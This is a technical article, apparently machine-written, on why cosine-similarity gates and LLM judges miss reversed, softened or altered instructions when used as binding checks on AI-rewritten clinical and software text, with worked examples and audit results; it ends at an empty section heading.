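# Embedding similarity and LLM judges as the main check on AI output in high-consequence settings: what they miss and how to use them

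## What a check has to establish, and the two methods in question

Automated evaluation uses software to decide whether text from an AI system is good enough to use. Much of it relies on two cheap methods. Embedding similarity turns texts into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and measures how close two lists are. An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) instructed to score a text, or to pass or fail it. Both methods suit jobs where a wrong score does little harm, such as search or comparing chatbots. Some teams now use them to check text that people or machines act on, including summaries of patient records and instructions to software agents.

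Suppose a clinical trial protocol contains the instruction "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness." An AI system rewrites the protocol for the staff, and the instruction now begins "Administer the study drug". In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) audited a deployed check with this pair of sentences, and the check passed the rewrite with a similarity of 0.96 out of 1.

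A person who sees both sentences needs no medical training to object, but it is harder to specify the standard a rewrite must meet. Before anyone may use a rewrite, a checker, human or machine, has to establish that staff who follow it will do what the protocol requires, for every participant the protocol covers. A shared topic and high lexical overlap (the share of words that two texts have in common) are not enough to establish this, because these two sentences share a topic and have very high overlap.

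### Entailment, contradiction, negation and numbers

One text entails another when the truth of the first guarantees or strongly supports the truth of the second. "The participant reported chest tightness at noon" entails "The participant reported a symptom". Entailment has a direction, and the second sentence does not entail the first, because the symptom might have been a headache. In the usual working definition, a text T entails a hypothesis H when people who read T would normally conclude that H is very probably true. This definition appears in *7th Textual Entailment Challenge @ TAC 2011* (2011), guidelines from NIST, the US standards institute, for a contest between entailment systems.

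That definition depends on what readers actually infer. In *Defining Textual Entailment*, Korman, Mack and colleagues prefer to ask what a reader "would be justified in inferring". That seems the better test for a protocol, since a tired reader may infer the wrong thing. Both definitions are looser than logical entailment. On Korman and colleagues' account, "Most of the passengers in the crash survived" entails that some died, although the sentence would still be true if everyone had lived.

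Entailment also depends on background knowledge. *A Survey of Paraphrasing and Textual Entailment Methods* (Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis, 2009) defines T as entailing H when T's meaning, together with a body of shared knowledge, logically implies H's meaning. "Hold the investigational product" entails "Withhold the study drug" only for a reader who knows that the investigational product is the study drug.

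Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis also treat paraphrase as entailment in both directions, and this is the standard a faithful rewrite has to meet. Instructions are neither true nor false, but each one can stand for a statement about what the protocol requires. Here is how some rewrites of the chest-tightness rule then come out:

| Rewrite | Does the original entail it? | Does it entail the original? | Does it contradict the original? |
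|---|---|---|---|
| Do not give the study drug to anyone who reports chest tightness. | yes | yes | no |
| Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports severe chest tightness. | yes | no | no |
| Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness or nausea. | no | yes | no |
| Administer the study drug to any participant who reports chest tightness. | no | no | yes |

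The "severe" version claims less than the original but still follows from it. A check that tests only whether the source implies the rewrite will therefore accept it, and a participant with mild tightness may then get the drug. The "nausea" version claims more than its source supports.

Summaries need a different standard, because a summary leaves things out on purpose and so cannot entail its source. A checker can require that the source entail every statement in the summary, but it also needs a separate list of the facts the summary must include.

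Two texts contradict each other when they cannot both be true of the same situation, as with "The participant received the drug at noon" and "The participant has never received the drug". *Finding Contradictions in Text* (de Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning, 2008) relaxes "cannot" to "extremely unlikely" and requires that both texts describe the same event. In its example, two sentences give different diameters but don't conflict, because one is about Pluto's moon and the other is about Titan. In the trial, "Administer" contradicts "Withhold" only if the drug, the participants and the symptom are the same.

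A check has to catch more than contradictions. A search for contradictions would catch "Administer" but pass the "severe" version. It would also pass other edits on Frias's list of meaning-breaking edits, such as softening "must" to "should" or deleting a constraint, since a protocol that no longer mentions chest tightness doesn't contradict anything.

Negation turns a statement into its denial, usually with a small word, as in "The participant did not report chest tightness." It is a poor guide to whether two statements contradict each other. The first rewrite in the table contains "not" but agrees with the original, while the last contradicts the original with an antonym ("withhold" for "administer", or the reverse) and no negating word.

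A numeric constraint, such as "Give no more than 40 mg a day," limits a quantity. A dose of 30 mg satisfies it and 60 mg breaks it, so the comparison has to treat the limit as a range. De Marneffe and colleagues' system did this, so it did not count "over 100" and "200" as a mismatch. Units are also part of the constraint, since 40 mg and 40 g have the same numeral but differ by a factor of 1,000.

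Some software tests for these relations directly. An entailment classifier learns from labelled examples to sort pairs of texts into entailment, contradiction or neither, a task researchers call natural language inference (NLI). Embedding similarity and LLM judges, the two most common cheap checks, produce their scores in other ways.

### Embeddings and LLM judges

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts can be compared by geometry. *Understanding the Influence of Synthetic Data for Text Embedders* (2025) describes the model as a function from any sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) to a point in a space of d dimensions, and follows common practice in estimating similarity by the cosine of the angle between two points:

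cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The numerator is the sum of the products of the two lists' matching entries, and the denominator is the product of their lengths as vectors. For the two-number embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), each of length 5, the result is 24/25, or 0.96. A cosine similarity of 1 means that the two lists point in the same direction. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers. OpenAI, which sells access to embedding models, describes the distance between embeddings as a measure of "relatedness" and recommends embeddings for search, clustering and classification, among other uses.

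Much of the appeal of embedding similarity is its speed. A model that reads two sentences together must run once for every pair, and 10,000 sentences make about 50 million pairs. In *Sentence-BERT*, Reimers and Gurevych (2019) estimate that comparing them all would take about 65 hours on the hardware of the time. Their model instead computes one embedding per sentence, by default the average of the vectors it produces for the sentence's tokens, and then compares the embeddings with simple arithmetic, which reduced the search time to about 5 seconds.

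A similarity gate accepts or rejects a text by comparing the cosine with a fixed threshold. Developers can get such gates ready-made. Frias found one in LlamaIndex, a toolkit for building LLM applications, that marks an answer as correct if its similarity to a reference answer reaches a threshold, set to 0.8 by default.

An LLM judge works from a prompt. According to *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025), the prompt contains the item to evaluate, the criteria, an instruction to score items singly or compare them, and optionally a reference such as a source document or a model answer. The judge returns a score, label or ranking, sometimes with an explanation or suggested corrections. The reference matters in the drug case because a judge that receives only the rewrite has a fluent clinical instruction and no protocol to check it against.

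The case for LLM judges is largely that they save people's time. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) presented them as a scalable substitute for human preferences, which are expensive to collect. Expert review costs even more. *Metric Match* (2026) puts the cost of an oncologist's labels at up to $500 an hour. In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025), clinicians needed about ten minutes to evaluate one summary of a patient's records, while the LLM judge took 22 seconds and cost 5 cents. At those rates, evaluating 10,000 summaries would take clinicians roughly 1,700 hours, while the judge would cost $500 in fees.

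The two methods also appeal because neither needs exact wording. A string match on "withhold the study drug" rejects "do not give the study drug", and people who write naturally will produce dozens of such variants. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, advises in its documentation that many test questions with slightly weaker automated grading are better than a few graded by hand. That is sensible advice for measuring a system's average quality, where errors in single grades partly cancel, but a decision to release one particular instruction to a ward depends on a single grade, so there are no other grades to offset an error.

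Chehbouni and colleagues identify four assumptions behind the use of LLM judges: that they can stand in for people, are capable evaluators, scale, and save money. They argue that people have adopted judges faster than the evidence for these assumptions justifies. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) criticises most pipelines for either treating a judge's output as the truth or correcting it with rules of thumb, without modelling how often the judge is wrong.

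### Signals, binding checks and high consequences

The consequences of a check's errors depend on what happens after an output fails the check. A signal is a check whose result informs a decision without settling it. For example, a poor score might move an output up a reviewer's queue, add it to an audit sample or send it to a second check. A binding check blocks any output or action that fails it, whatever the other scores are.

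The difference lies in how the score is used, and the same software can serve either way. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes both arrangements for tests with several graders. In one, the weighted combined score must reach a threshold; in the other, every grader must pass. Suppose the "Administer" rewrite receives four equally weighted scores of 1.0 for style, 1.0 for completeness, 0.96 for similarity and 0 for agreement with the protocol's action. The average is 0.74, so with a threshold of 0.7 the rewrite goes out, even though the last score correctly marked it as a failure. If agreement with the protocol's action is a binding check, the rewrite is blocked regardless of the other three scores.

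When an output passes a binding check, that means only that the check gave no reason to block it. Teams can forget this with a similarity gate, which looks strict because it blocks outputs that score below its threshold. If no other check follows the gate, every output it passes is in effect approved. A binding check therefore has to be reliable on the exact property it checks, so rules, lookups, calculations and proofs are the natural candidates.

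Whether a use of text is high-consequence depends on how much harm a fault would do, whether anyone could undo it, and whether somebody downstream would catch it in time. The chest-tightness rule is high-consequence on all three counts because a participant could be injured, nobody can take back a dose, and a nurse who has only the rewritten protocol has no reason to doubt it. The stakes would be much lower if the same faulty sentence were in a draft that the protocol's author will compare line by line with the original. The stakes therefore depend on where the text goes next, and labels like "medical" or "legal" are too coarse to determine them. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) makes a similar distinction, accepting that LLM ratings may replace human ones in low-stakes settings with a well-defined target and limited consequences of error, but keeping expert ratings as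 the standard for safety assessment.

### Counting a check's errors

In a hypothetical example, a team scores 100 rewritten instructions by their similarity to the originals. Clinicians then determine that 10 of the rewrites are faulty and 90 are correct.

| Similarity score | Faulty rewrites | Correct rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.80 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.80 to 0.90 | 3 | 27 |
| above 0.90 | 1 | 54 |
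| Total | 10 | 90 |

A gate at 0.80 flags the top row. It catches 6 faulty rewrites and lets through 4, which are missed faults. It also flags 9 correct rewrites, which are false alarms. Research papers mostly use the terms "false negative" and "false positive", whose meanings swap depending on whether the author counts a fault or a pass as positive. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) points out that some statistics also change with this choice. Precision, for example, is the share of "positive" verdicts that are right. For this gate it is 40% if a fault is positive (6 of 15) and 95% if a pass is (81 of 85).

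Plain accuracy misleads when faults are rare. The gate at 0.80 classifies 87 of the 100 rewrites correctly, but a gate that passes everything would classify 90 correctly while catching no faults. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the share of faulty items flagged and the share of correct items passed. The gate at 0.80 scores (60% + 90%) / 2 = 75%, while the gate that passes everything scores 50%, the same as chance.

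At a threshold of 0.90, the gate flags 9 of the 10 faulty rewrites and passes 54 of the 90 correct ones. Its balanced accuracy is (90% + 60%) / 2, again 75%, but missed faults fall from 4 to 1 and false alarms rise from 9 to 36. Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy for choosing a judge that will compare how often different models misbehave, where both kinds of error distort the result. In a drug trial the two errors have very different consequences, so an evaluation needs to report the raw counts alongside balanced accuracy.

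AUROC does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a score ranks a random faulty item as worse than a random correct one, with ties counting half. The table's 10 faulty and 90 correct rewrites form 900 such pairs. If scores in the same row are treated as tied, the 6 faulty rewrites in the top row contribute 513 to the total, the 3 in the middle row 202.5, and the last one 27. The AUROC is therefore 742.5 / 900 = 0.825. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and below 0.5 faulty texts tend to get better scores than correct ones.

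A check can have a respectable-sounding AUROC of 0.825 and still miss a very serious error. Suppose the one faulty rewrite that scores above 0.90 is "Administer the study drug", at 0.96. A threshold of 0.96 or lower doesn't catch it. Any higher threshold also flags at least 36 correct rewrites, plus any of the other 54 that score below it.

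## Why cosine similarity cannot stand for entailment

The gate passed "Administer the study drug" because of how an embedding model produces its vectors and how the similarity formula compares them, so a better threshold would not fix the gate.

### From a sentence to a cosine

The model splits a sentence into tokens and gives each token a vector. Its layers then adjust each vector based on the others, so "drug" has a slightly different vector after "withhold" than after "administer". The model then has to reduce these vectors to one for the whole text. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (Shah, Badhe and Kathrotia, 2026) describes the two usual ways to do this, which are to average all the token vectors, as Sentence-BERT does by default, or to keep only the vector of a special token at the start of the text. The chest-tightness rule has eleven words. Under averaging, if each word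 is one token, the word that carries the whole instruction contributes one eleventh of the average, plus any effect it had on its neighbours' vectors.

Nearly all embedding models then scale the result to length 1. The lengths in the cosine formula drop out, so the cosine of u and v is simply their dot product, and it fixes the distance between them:

|u − v|² = |u|² + |v|² − 2(u · v) = 2 − 2 cos(u, v)

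At a cosine of 0.96, the squared distance is 0.08 and the distance is about 0.28.

### What training puts close together

Which texts end up close depends on the training. Developers mostly use contrastive training, which starts from pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and a passage that answers it. The model sees a batch of B pairs and compares each question with its own passage and with the other B − 1 passages, which serve as negatives. A common loss function, InfoNCE, is

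loss = −log [ exp(s₊/τ) / Σ exp(sⱼ/τ) ]

Here s₊ is the question's similarity to its own passage, the sum runs over all B passages, and the constant τ controls how much weight the loss gives to the wrong passages closest to the question. Training lowers the loss by moving each question's embedding closer to that of its own passage and farther from those of the other passages.

The loss rewards the model only for distinctions that help it tell the right passage from the others in the batch. If the others are about tax law and football, recognising the topic is enough. Shah and colleagues say that random negatives teach "coarse-grained topic separation" and little nuance. A passage about dosing rules in trials would suit both a question about withholding the drug and one about administering it, so training pulls the embeddings of both questions towards the same region.

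Developers can choose harder negatives when they train an embedding model. Supervised SimCSE, a widely used training method, takes labelled NLI pairs, pulls entailments together and pushes contradictions apart. *Sentence Representations via Gaussian Embedding* (Yoda et al., 2023) reports that a SimCSE model with a similarity threshold separated entailments from all other pairs with 75% accuracy on SNLI and 78% on MNLI, two large NLI collections. Always answering "no" would score about 65%, because roughly two thirds of the pairs in both are not entailments. Training can therefore bring cosine similarity closer to tracking entailment, but it cannot make cosine depend on the order of the two sentences, as entailment does.

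### One score for two questions

The cosine of u and v equals the cosine of v and u, because multiplication gives the same result in either order. Entailment depends on the order. "The patient takes 5 mg of warfarin daily" entails "The patient takes warfarin", but the second sentence does not entail the first.

Suppose a gate checks summaries against records. If the record contains the longer sentence, which states a dose, and the summary contains the shorter one, which does not, the summary is correct. If the sentences are swapped, the AI system has invented the dose. Both cases produce the same cosine, s, so a threshold at or below s passes the invented dose, and a higher one blocks the correct summary.

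On a test set that contains each one-way entailment in both orders, cosine similarity does no better than chance at separating correct outputs from faulty ones, however good the embedding model is. Half the outputs are correct and half are faulty, and each pair gets the same score in both orders, so the two halves have identical sets of scores. A threshold that flags 30% of the faulty outputs therefore also flags 30% of the correct ones, which gives a balanced accuracy of (30% + 70%) / 2 = 50%. Balanced accuracy is 50% at every other threshold too, and AUROC is exactly 0.5.

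This argument applies when one model embeds both texts the same way. Shah and colleagues note that some search systems use separate encoders for queries and documents, and swapping the texts in those systems can change the score. But that asymmetry is meant for search, and *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) describes an "asymmetric" task as typically one that matches a short query to a long passage with different wording. Training a model for that task gives no particular reason to expect a higher score for the warfarin sentences in the order that preserves the truth.

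### Two claims near the same source

High similarity to a source also fails to make claims consistent with one another. A cosine of 0.96 corresponds to an angle of about 16.3 degrees. If claims A and B both score 0.96 against a source, the angle between A and B is at most 32.5 degrees. Schubert (2021), in *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity*, derives the general bound, which here gives

cos(A, B) ≥ 0.96 × 0.96 − √((1 − 0.96²)(1 − 0.96²)) = 0.9216 − 0.0784 = 0.8432

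If texts A and B each have a cosine similarity of 0.96 with a source, they must score at least 0.84 against each other, which is enough to pass a gate at LlamaIndex's default threshold of 0.8. This bound holds whatever the texts mean. Suppose the source is "The patient takes warfarin", A gives the total daily dose as 5 mg, B gives it as 10 mg, and both score 0.96 against it. A and B contradict each other, and the source supports neither, but a gate at 0.96 passes both.

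A stricter similarity threshold can still accept claims that contradict each other. If two claims each have a cosine of at least t with the same reference text, where t is positive, their cosine with each other is at least 2t² − 1, so raising t forces accepted claims closer together in the embedding space. An embedding model could in principle learn to keep contradictory claims far apart, but the geometry does not require it.

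### Does Euclidean distance do better?

Replacing cosine similarity with Euclidean distance does not change how pairs are ranked when the embeddings have unit length, because the distance is √(2 − 2cos), which falls whenever the cosine rises. A gate at a cosine of 0.80 therefore makes the same decisions as a gate at a distance of 0.63. *How Small Transformation Expose the Weakness of Semantic Similarity Measures* (Nikiema, Djiré and colleagues, 2025) reports that Euclidean distance beat cosine by 24–66% on identical embeddings, but if those embeddings had unit length, the gain can't have come from better ranking.

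The 24–66% figure comes from computer code, which the team embedded with a model called CodeBERT. These are the average scores, with distance converted to a similarity:

| Pair of programs | Score should be | Cosine | Euclidean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same program after cosmetic changes | high | 0.998 | 0.688 |
| Same task in two programming languages | high | 0.992 | 0.595 |
| Program and a version with altered behaviour | low | 0.999 | 0.758 |
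| Unrelated programs | low | 0.966 | 0.331 |

Scores for pairs that should score low fell by 24% (from 0.999 to 0.758) and 66% (from 0.966 to 0.331), so the reported improvement is the size of these drops. But scores for pairs that should score high also fell, by 31% and 40%. Altered programs still score higher on average than programs with cosmetic changes, and the four averages are in the same order as before.

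Most of the gain from Euclidean distance looks like the effect of a stretched scale. Nikiema and colleagues suggest that the measure helps because it uses the vectors' lengths, which cosine discards, but the averages can be roughly reproduced without that information. If every vector had the same length, say 7, and the score were 1 / (1 + distance), a common conversion, the cosines alone would give about 0.69, 0.53, 0.76 and 0.35 for the four rows, close to the reported values. Stretching the scale can make a threshold easier to set by eye, but it does little to separate good pairs from bad ones.

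The gain disappears on ordinary text. For sentences that Nikiema and colleagues had negated, reversed with antonyms or shuffled, Euclidean distance raised the average scores of four embedding models by 0.01 to 0.03, when it should have lowered them. They conclude that for text the weakness lies mainly in the embeddings. Euclidean distance is also symmetric, as *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?* (2026) points out, so, like cosine similarity, it can't show which of two sentences entails the other.

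### Recovering the direction

The embeddings may still contain the information needed to detect entailment. Cosine similarity reduces two vectors, each with hundreds of numbers, to a single number, but a classifier that receives both vectors, always with the source first, can use them in other ways. Moreira, Marinho and colleagues (2026) trained small neural networks to do this in *Native Hierarchical and Compositional Representations with Subspace Embeddings*. On SNLI, the networks separated entailment from everything else with 90–92% accuracy, and sorted pairs into entailment, contradiction and neither with 84–86% accuracy. That is far above the 75% from thresholding SimCSE, although the underlying models and training also differ. Another option is a cross-encoder, a slower model that reads both texts together. Shah and colleagues note that it can capture negation and exact matches that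 a single vector often loses.

A different approach is to build direction into the score. In GaussCSE, Yoda and colleagues' method, the model represents each sentence as a Gaussian distribution, with a mean and a variance in every dimension, instead of a point. The score is

sim(A‖B) = 1 / (1 + KL(A‖B))

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly distribution B approximates distribution A. It changes when A and B swap places. In one dimension, take two distributions with the same mean and give the longer warfarin sentence a standard deviation of 2 and the shorter one a standard deviation of 1. Then sim(shorter‖longer) is 0.76 and sim(longer‖shorter) is 0.55. The higher score identifies the longer sentence as the one that entails the other.

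The model has to learn which sentences should get the wide distributions. Yoda and colleagues trained it with entailments as positive examples and with contradictions and reversed entailments as negative ones. They then gave it known entailment pairs and asked which sentence entailed the other. The version built on the language model RoBERTa-large was right 97% of the time on SNLI, 94% on MNLI and 87% on SICK, a third NLI collection. Always picking the longer sentence gets 93%, 83% and 69%, so SICK is the most informative of these tests. When the team left the reversed pairs out of training, accuracy fell to between 55% and 71%, which suggests that an asymmetric formula is of little use without training examples that show which way entailment runs.

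GaussCSE was no better than SimCSE at detecting whether an entailment exists; both averaged about 80% across the three collections. As a check on clinical text, GaussCSE would still be wrong too often about whether the source supports the claim.

Researchers continue to develop directional scores. *Role-Aware Neural Convex Divergence Heads for Asymmetric Representation Learning* (2026) adds a learned divergence D to Sentence-BERT vectors and measures the gap D(x, y) − D(y, x), which would be zero for every pair if D were cosine distance. Moreira and colleagues replace each vector with a subspace, such as a line or plane through the origin, and score how much of one subspace lies inside the other. They report AUROCs above 0.90 on hypotheses that combine one statement with the negation of another, against 0.49 to 0.69 for classifiers on ordinary vectors. However, they represented "A and not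 B" for the ordinary vectors by subtracting one vector from another. The low figures therefore show that subtraction is a poor substitute for negation, but the comparison did not test classifiers on embeddings of sentences containing "not".

### What the dimension limit covers

*On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) shows that for any fixed number of dimensions, there are search tasks that no embedding model can perform perfectly. People sometimes cite this theorem as proof that embeddings can't represent meaning. It concerns a search system with a list of queries and a set of relevant documents for each. This can be written as a grid, with +1 where a document is relevant to a query and −1 where it isn't. The grid's sign rank is the smallest number of dimensions in which some choice of query and document vectors gives dot products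 with exactly those signs. The minimum number of dimensions needed to rank relevant documents above irrelevant ones for every query is either the sign rank or one less. The theorem follows because there are grids with arbitrarily high sign rank.

The limit turns out to be mild in the case that the paper examines most closely, where every possible set of k documents is the right answer to some query. Weller and colleagues acknowledge in a revised version that the sign rank then depends only on k. According to Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, it is at most 2k + 1, so five dimensions are enough for all pairs from a collection of any size, given unlimited numerical precision. Practical systems need a margin m, meaning that relevant documents score at least m and irrelevant ones at most −m. The revised bound on the dimension d for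 n documents is

d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/m)

where C(n, k) is the number of possible sets. For all pairs from 50,000 documents and a margin of 0.1, it requires at least nine dimensions. Bangachev and colleagues also prove that the best possible margin needs a dimension proportional to k log(n/k), which grows very slowly with the size of the collection.

Real embedding models still did badly on LIMIT, a dataset that Weller and colleagues built to stress-test them. It has 50,000 short documents about what people like and 1,000 queries such as "Who likes apples?", each with two correct documents. Models with 1,024 to 4,096 dimensions struggled to get even 20% of the correct documents into their top 100, while BM25, an older keyword method, scored almost perfectly. Too few dimensions can't be the whole explanation, because the team fitted a 46-document version into 12 dimensions by optimising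 the vectors directly, and the embedding models failed on that version too.

In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) traced the problem to the step that turns a query's text into a vector. Across 20 datasets, including LIMIT, they kept the document vectors fixed and computed a good query vector for each query. On nearly all the datasets, these vectors retrieved at least 95% of the correct documents. Models that had to produce the vector from the text rarely exceeded 50%. After fine-tuning on LIMIT, one model retrieved all the correct documents for its training queries but only 7% for new ones.

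These results all concern which sets of documents a search can return, not negation. A single dimension is enough to put "withhold" on one side of zero and "administer" on the other. When a model gives the two instructions nearly the same vector, the cause is more likely to be training that never required it to separate them than a lack of dimensions.

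## Negation and reversed instructions in similarity gates

Reversing an instruction usually changes only a word or two, while a full, faithful restatement replaces nearly all of its words. A score that depends mostly on wording will therefore rate the reversal as closer to the original. Frias measured lexical overlap by dividing the number of distinct words that appear in both texts by the number that appear in either. The chest-tightness rule has an overlap of 9/13, or 0.69, with its reversal, "Administer the study drug to any participant who reports chest tightness." Its overlap with a faithful restatement, "If someone's chest feels tight, do not give them the investigational product," is only 2/21, or 0.10. In Frias's test texts, natural reversals averaged about 0.72 and full restatements about 0.06.

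### Separating wording from meaning

The same writing habit distorts tests of embeddings. If test writers create each reversal by changing a word but write each paraphrase from scratch, the reversals consistently share more words with the original than the paraphrases do. A bad result then can't show whether the embedding model missed the reversal or just responded to the shared words. Frias reproduced this pattern with nine configurations of seven embedding models on two tasks. AUROC was exactly 0 in 13 of the 18 combinations, meaning every reversal scored higher than every faithful restatement, and it never rose above 0.04. Word overlap could explain these scores, so they don't establish that embeddings get negation backwards.

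Frias then built a test set that varies meaning and wording independently. Each original has four variants, which for the chest-tightness rule might look like this:

| | High overlap | Low overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Same decision | Withhold the study drug from every participant who reports chest tightness. | If someone's chest feels tight, do not give them the investigational product. |
| Opposite decision | Administer the study drug to any participant who reports chest tightness. | If someone's chest feels tight, go ahead and give them the investigational product. |

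Word overlap is roughly constant within a column, so comparing the rows there tests whether the score changes with the decision. Comparing the columns within a row tests whether it changes with the wording. The two tasks were to tell whether two hypotheses were the same and whether a rewrite had kept a constraint. Each task had ten originals, which gave 80 pairs in total.

All nine configurations separated high from low overlap almost perfectly, with AUROCs of 0.975 to 1. When overlap was held constant, their AUROCs on the decision ranged from 0.44 to 0.815, with medians of 0.74 for hypotheses and 0.73 for constraints. The configuration that Frias found in a deployed product scored 0.535 for hypotheses and 0.44 for constraints, about chance.

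Some encoders did much better. For a gate, the most important test is telling a full reversal from a paraphrase with equally high overlap. On this test, the embedding models bge and mxbai both reached AUROCs of about 0.90 for hypotheses. For constraints, bge reached 0.79 and mxbai 0.82. The common claim that embeddings cannot represent negation is therefore too strong.

Frias nearly published a similar claim. In an early comparison, reversals moved the embedding less than restatements did in all 180 cases, by a factor of 2.6 to 10.3. But the reversals shared most of their words with the originals, while the restatements shared almost none. When word overlap was matched, reversals moved the embedding more in 29 of 36 comparisons.

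In *MOLDCAST*, Banerjee and Usbeck (2026) found further evidence in favour of embeddings. They took pairs of nearly identical Wikipedia sentences, from before and after a factual edit, where one supported a claim and the other refuted it. They paraphrased each sentence by translating it into German and back, then compared the paraphrase with both sentences in the pair. Cosine similarity ranked the sentence that contradicted the paraphrase above the one that agreed with it for only 1.2% of 3,932 paraphrases. This result provides little evidence about negation, however, because negation accounts for 1% of the edits (61% change a number). The paraphrases also keep every number and capitalised word, so simple word matching would often find the right sentence too. Finally, the test ranks two candidates, whereas a gate has to accept or reject a single rewrite on its own.

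Banerjee and Usbeck found another shortcut in older benchmarks for finding contradictions, where GPT-4 had written the contradictions and the paraphrases in recognisably different styles. When they replaced what their model had learned about each query with an average over all queries, the model kept 79–95% of its improvement over cosine, so it had mostly learned to recognise how GPT-4 writes contradictions. A high score on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a method compares the two texts.

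### What the deployed guard missed

The product that Frias audited used a "drift guard" to check that a rewritten instruction kept its meaning. The guard defined drift as 1 minus cosine similarity and flagged anything above 0.4, so it passed any rewrite with a similarity of at least 0.60. Frias tested it on 56 rewrites with meaning-breaking edits (sets of 26 and 30) and 15 faithful rewrites. The guard flagged none of the 71, and the lowest similarity among the faulty rewrites was 0.832.

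The AUROCs for each type of edit show how the underlying score ranks faulty rewrites against faithful ones:

| Edit | AUROC, first set | AUROC, second set |
|---|---|---|
| "must" softened to "should" | 0.000 | 0.125 |
| changed quantity or unit | 0.160 | 0.067 |
| negation | 0.433 | 0.442 |
| deleted constraint | 0.480 | 0.467 |

Negation is the error people usually suspect, and similarity scores detected it at close to chance. They did far worse on softened obligations and changed quantities, because these edits leave nearly all the other text unchanged. In the first set, every rewrite that turned "must" into "should" scored higher than every faithful rewrite. In a protocol, that edit can turn a requirement to withhold a drug into a recommendation, and a nurse might reasonably give the drug anyway.

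Changing the threshold would not have fixed the guard, because the faithful rewrites scored between 0.869 and 0.993 and the faulty ones between 0.832 and 0.9997. A threshold low enough to pass every faithful rewrite would also pass "Administer the study drug", which scored 0.96. Blocking every faulty rewrite would require a threshold above 0.9997, which would block every faithful one too. Even when Frias chose the best threshold using the test data, balanced accuracy was only 57% on the first set and 55% on the second.

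*Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026), a paper about caches that reuse stored answers, shows algebraically that if a wrong match scores at least as high as a right one, every threshold that admits the right match also admits the wrong one.

### Why one threshold fails even with a good encoder

The AUROCs near 0.90 come from comparisons in which all the texts have similar overlap. A gate in use receives a mix of light edits and complete rewrites, and the best threshold for one kind is wrong for the other. For example, a hypothetical encoder might score light edits at 0.97 if faithful and 0.93 if reversed, and heavy rewordings at 0.74 if faithful and 0.66 if reversed. A threshold of 0.95 works for the light edits but rejects every heavy rewording, while a threshold of 0.70 works for the rewordings but passes the reversed light edits.

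Frias found gaps of this size in practice. The best threshold differed by 0.11 to 0.56 between low-overlap and high-overlap texts, with a median of 0.26. Using one threshold for both lowered balanced accuracy by 5 to 15 points. Developers rarely tune the threshold. Frias collected five values from released software and a vendor's recommendation (0.30, 0.40, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.95) and tried each with all nine configurations on both tasks. Balanced accuracy ranged from 45% to 70%, with a median of 52.5%.

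Frias also tested two ready-made components at their default settings. LlamaIndex's answer grader accepted between 43% and 85% of wrong answers, depending on the embedding model. LangChain, another toolkit for LLM applications, has a filter that removes documents that look redundant. When two documents disagreed, the filter dropped one as a duplicate 20–90% of the time, so the remaining documents would show no sign of the disagreement.

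A very strict threshold reduces errors but accepts far fewer matches. *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (2026) tested a cache that reuses an old answer when a new query is similar enough to an earlier one. On short search queries, a threshold of 0.80 let the cache answer 85.6% of queries, with an error rate of 34.3%. At 0.99, the error rate fell to 1.4%, but the cache answered only 10.9% of queries. That may be acceptable for a cache, because a rejected query just goes to the model. A gate on protocol rewrites that behaved the same way would send most faithful rewrites back to a person.

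### Repairs that did not survive new text

Frias wrote down in advance what would count as success, then tuned the obvious repairs on the balanced test set and ran them on the two sets of edits from the guard's audit. Frias had produced the second set in a separate session with no access to the earlier texts or the code. On all the measures below, a score of 0.5 is chance level.

Replacing the guard's encoder with mxbai, one of the two best at matched overlap, gave 0.485 on the first set and 0.433 on the second. A better encoder doesn't help much when the faulty texts are lightly edited and many of the faithful ones are heavily reworded.

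The more promising repair gave the gate both the cosine and the lexical overlap, so that it could in effect require higher similarity when texts shared more words. Frias predicted that it would pass. It scored 0.750 on the first set and 0.533 on the second, where the target was 0.70. In the first set, the faithful rewrites had overlaps of 0.11 to 0.50, while the faulty ones averaged about 0.65, so high overlap was a useful warning sign. In the second set, the faithful rewrites had overlaps of 0.06 to 0.79, so high overlap was no longer a useful warning sign. A team that tested only on the first set would have shipped a gate that did little better than chance on text from another source.

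In an earlier test, an entailment classifier used in place of cosine similarity also scored lower on the second set, with an AUROC of 0.533 compared with 0.831 on the first. The confidence interval for the second figure is 0.36 to 0.71, so the classifier could be moderately useful or useless on that set.

All of these numbers come from small samples. The balanced set has ten pairs per cell for each task, and most of the confidence intervals for single comparisons include chance. The first set of edits contains only five faithful rewrites, so one unusual sentence can shift a score substantially. One language model generated the texts, which are mostly short software or clinical instructions, and one annotator labelled them. Frias audited one deployed system from end to end. The guard's failure on its 56 edits is hard to dispute, since even the edit closest to the threshold cleared it by 0.23.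 The ranking of edit types and the failure of the repairs need replication on other people's text.

### Other tests of negation

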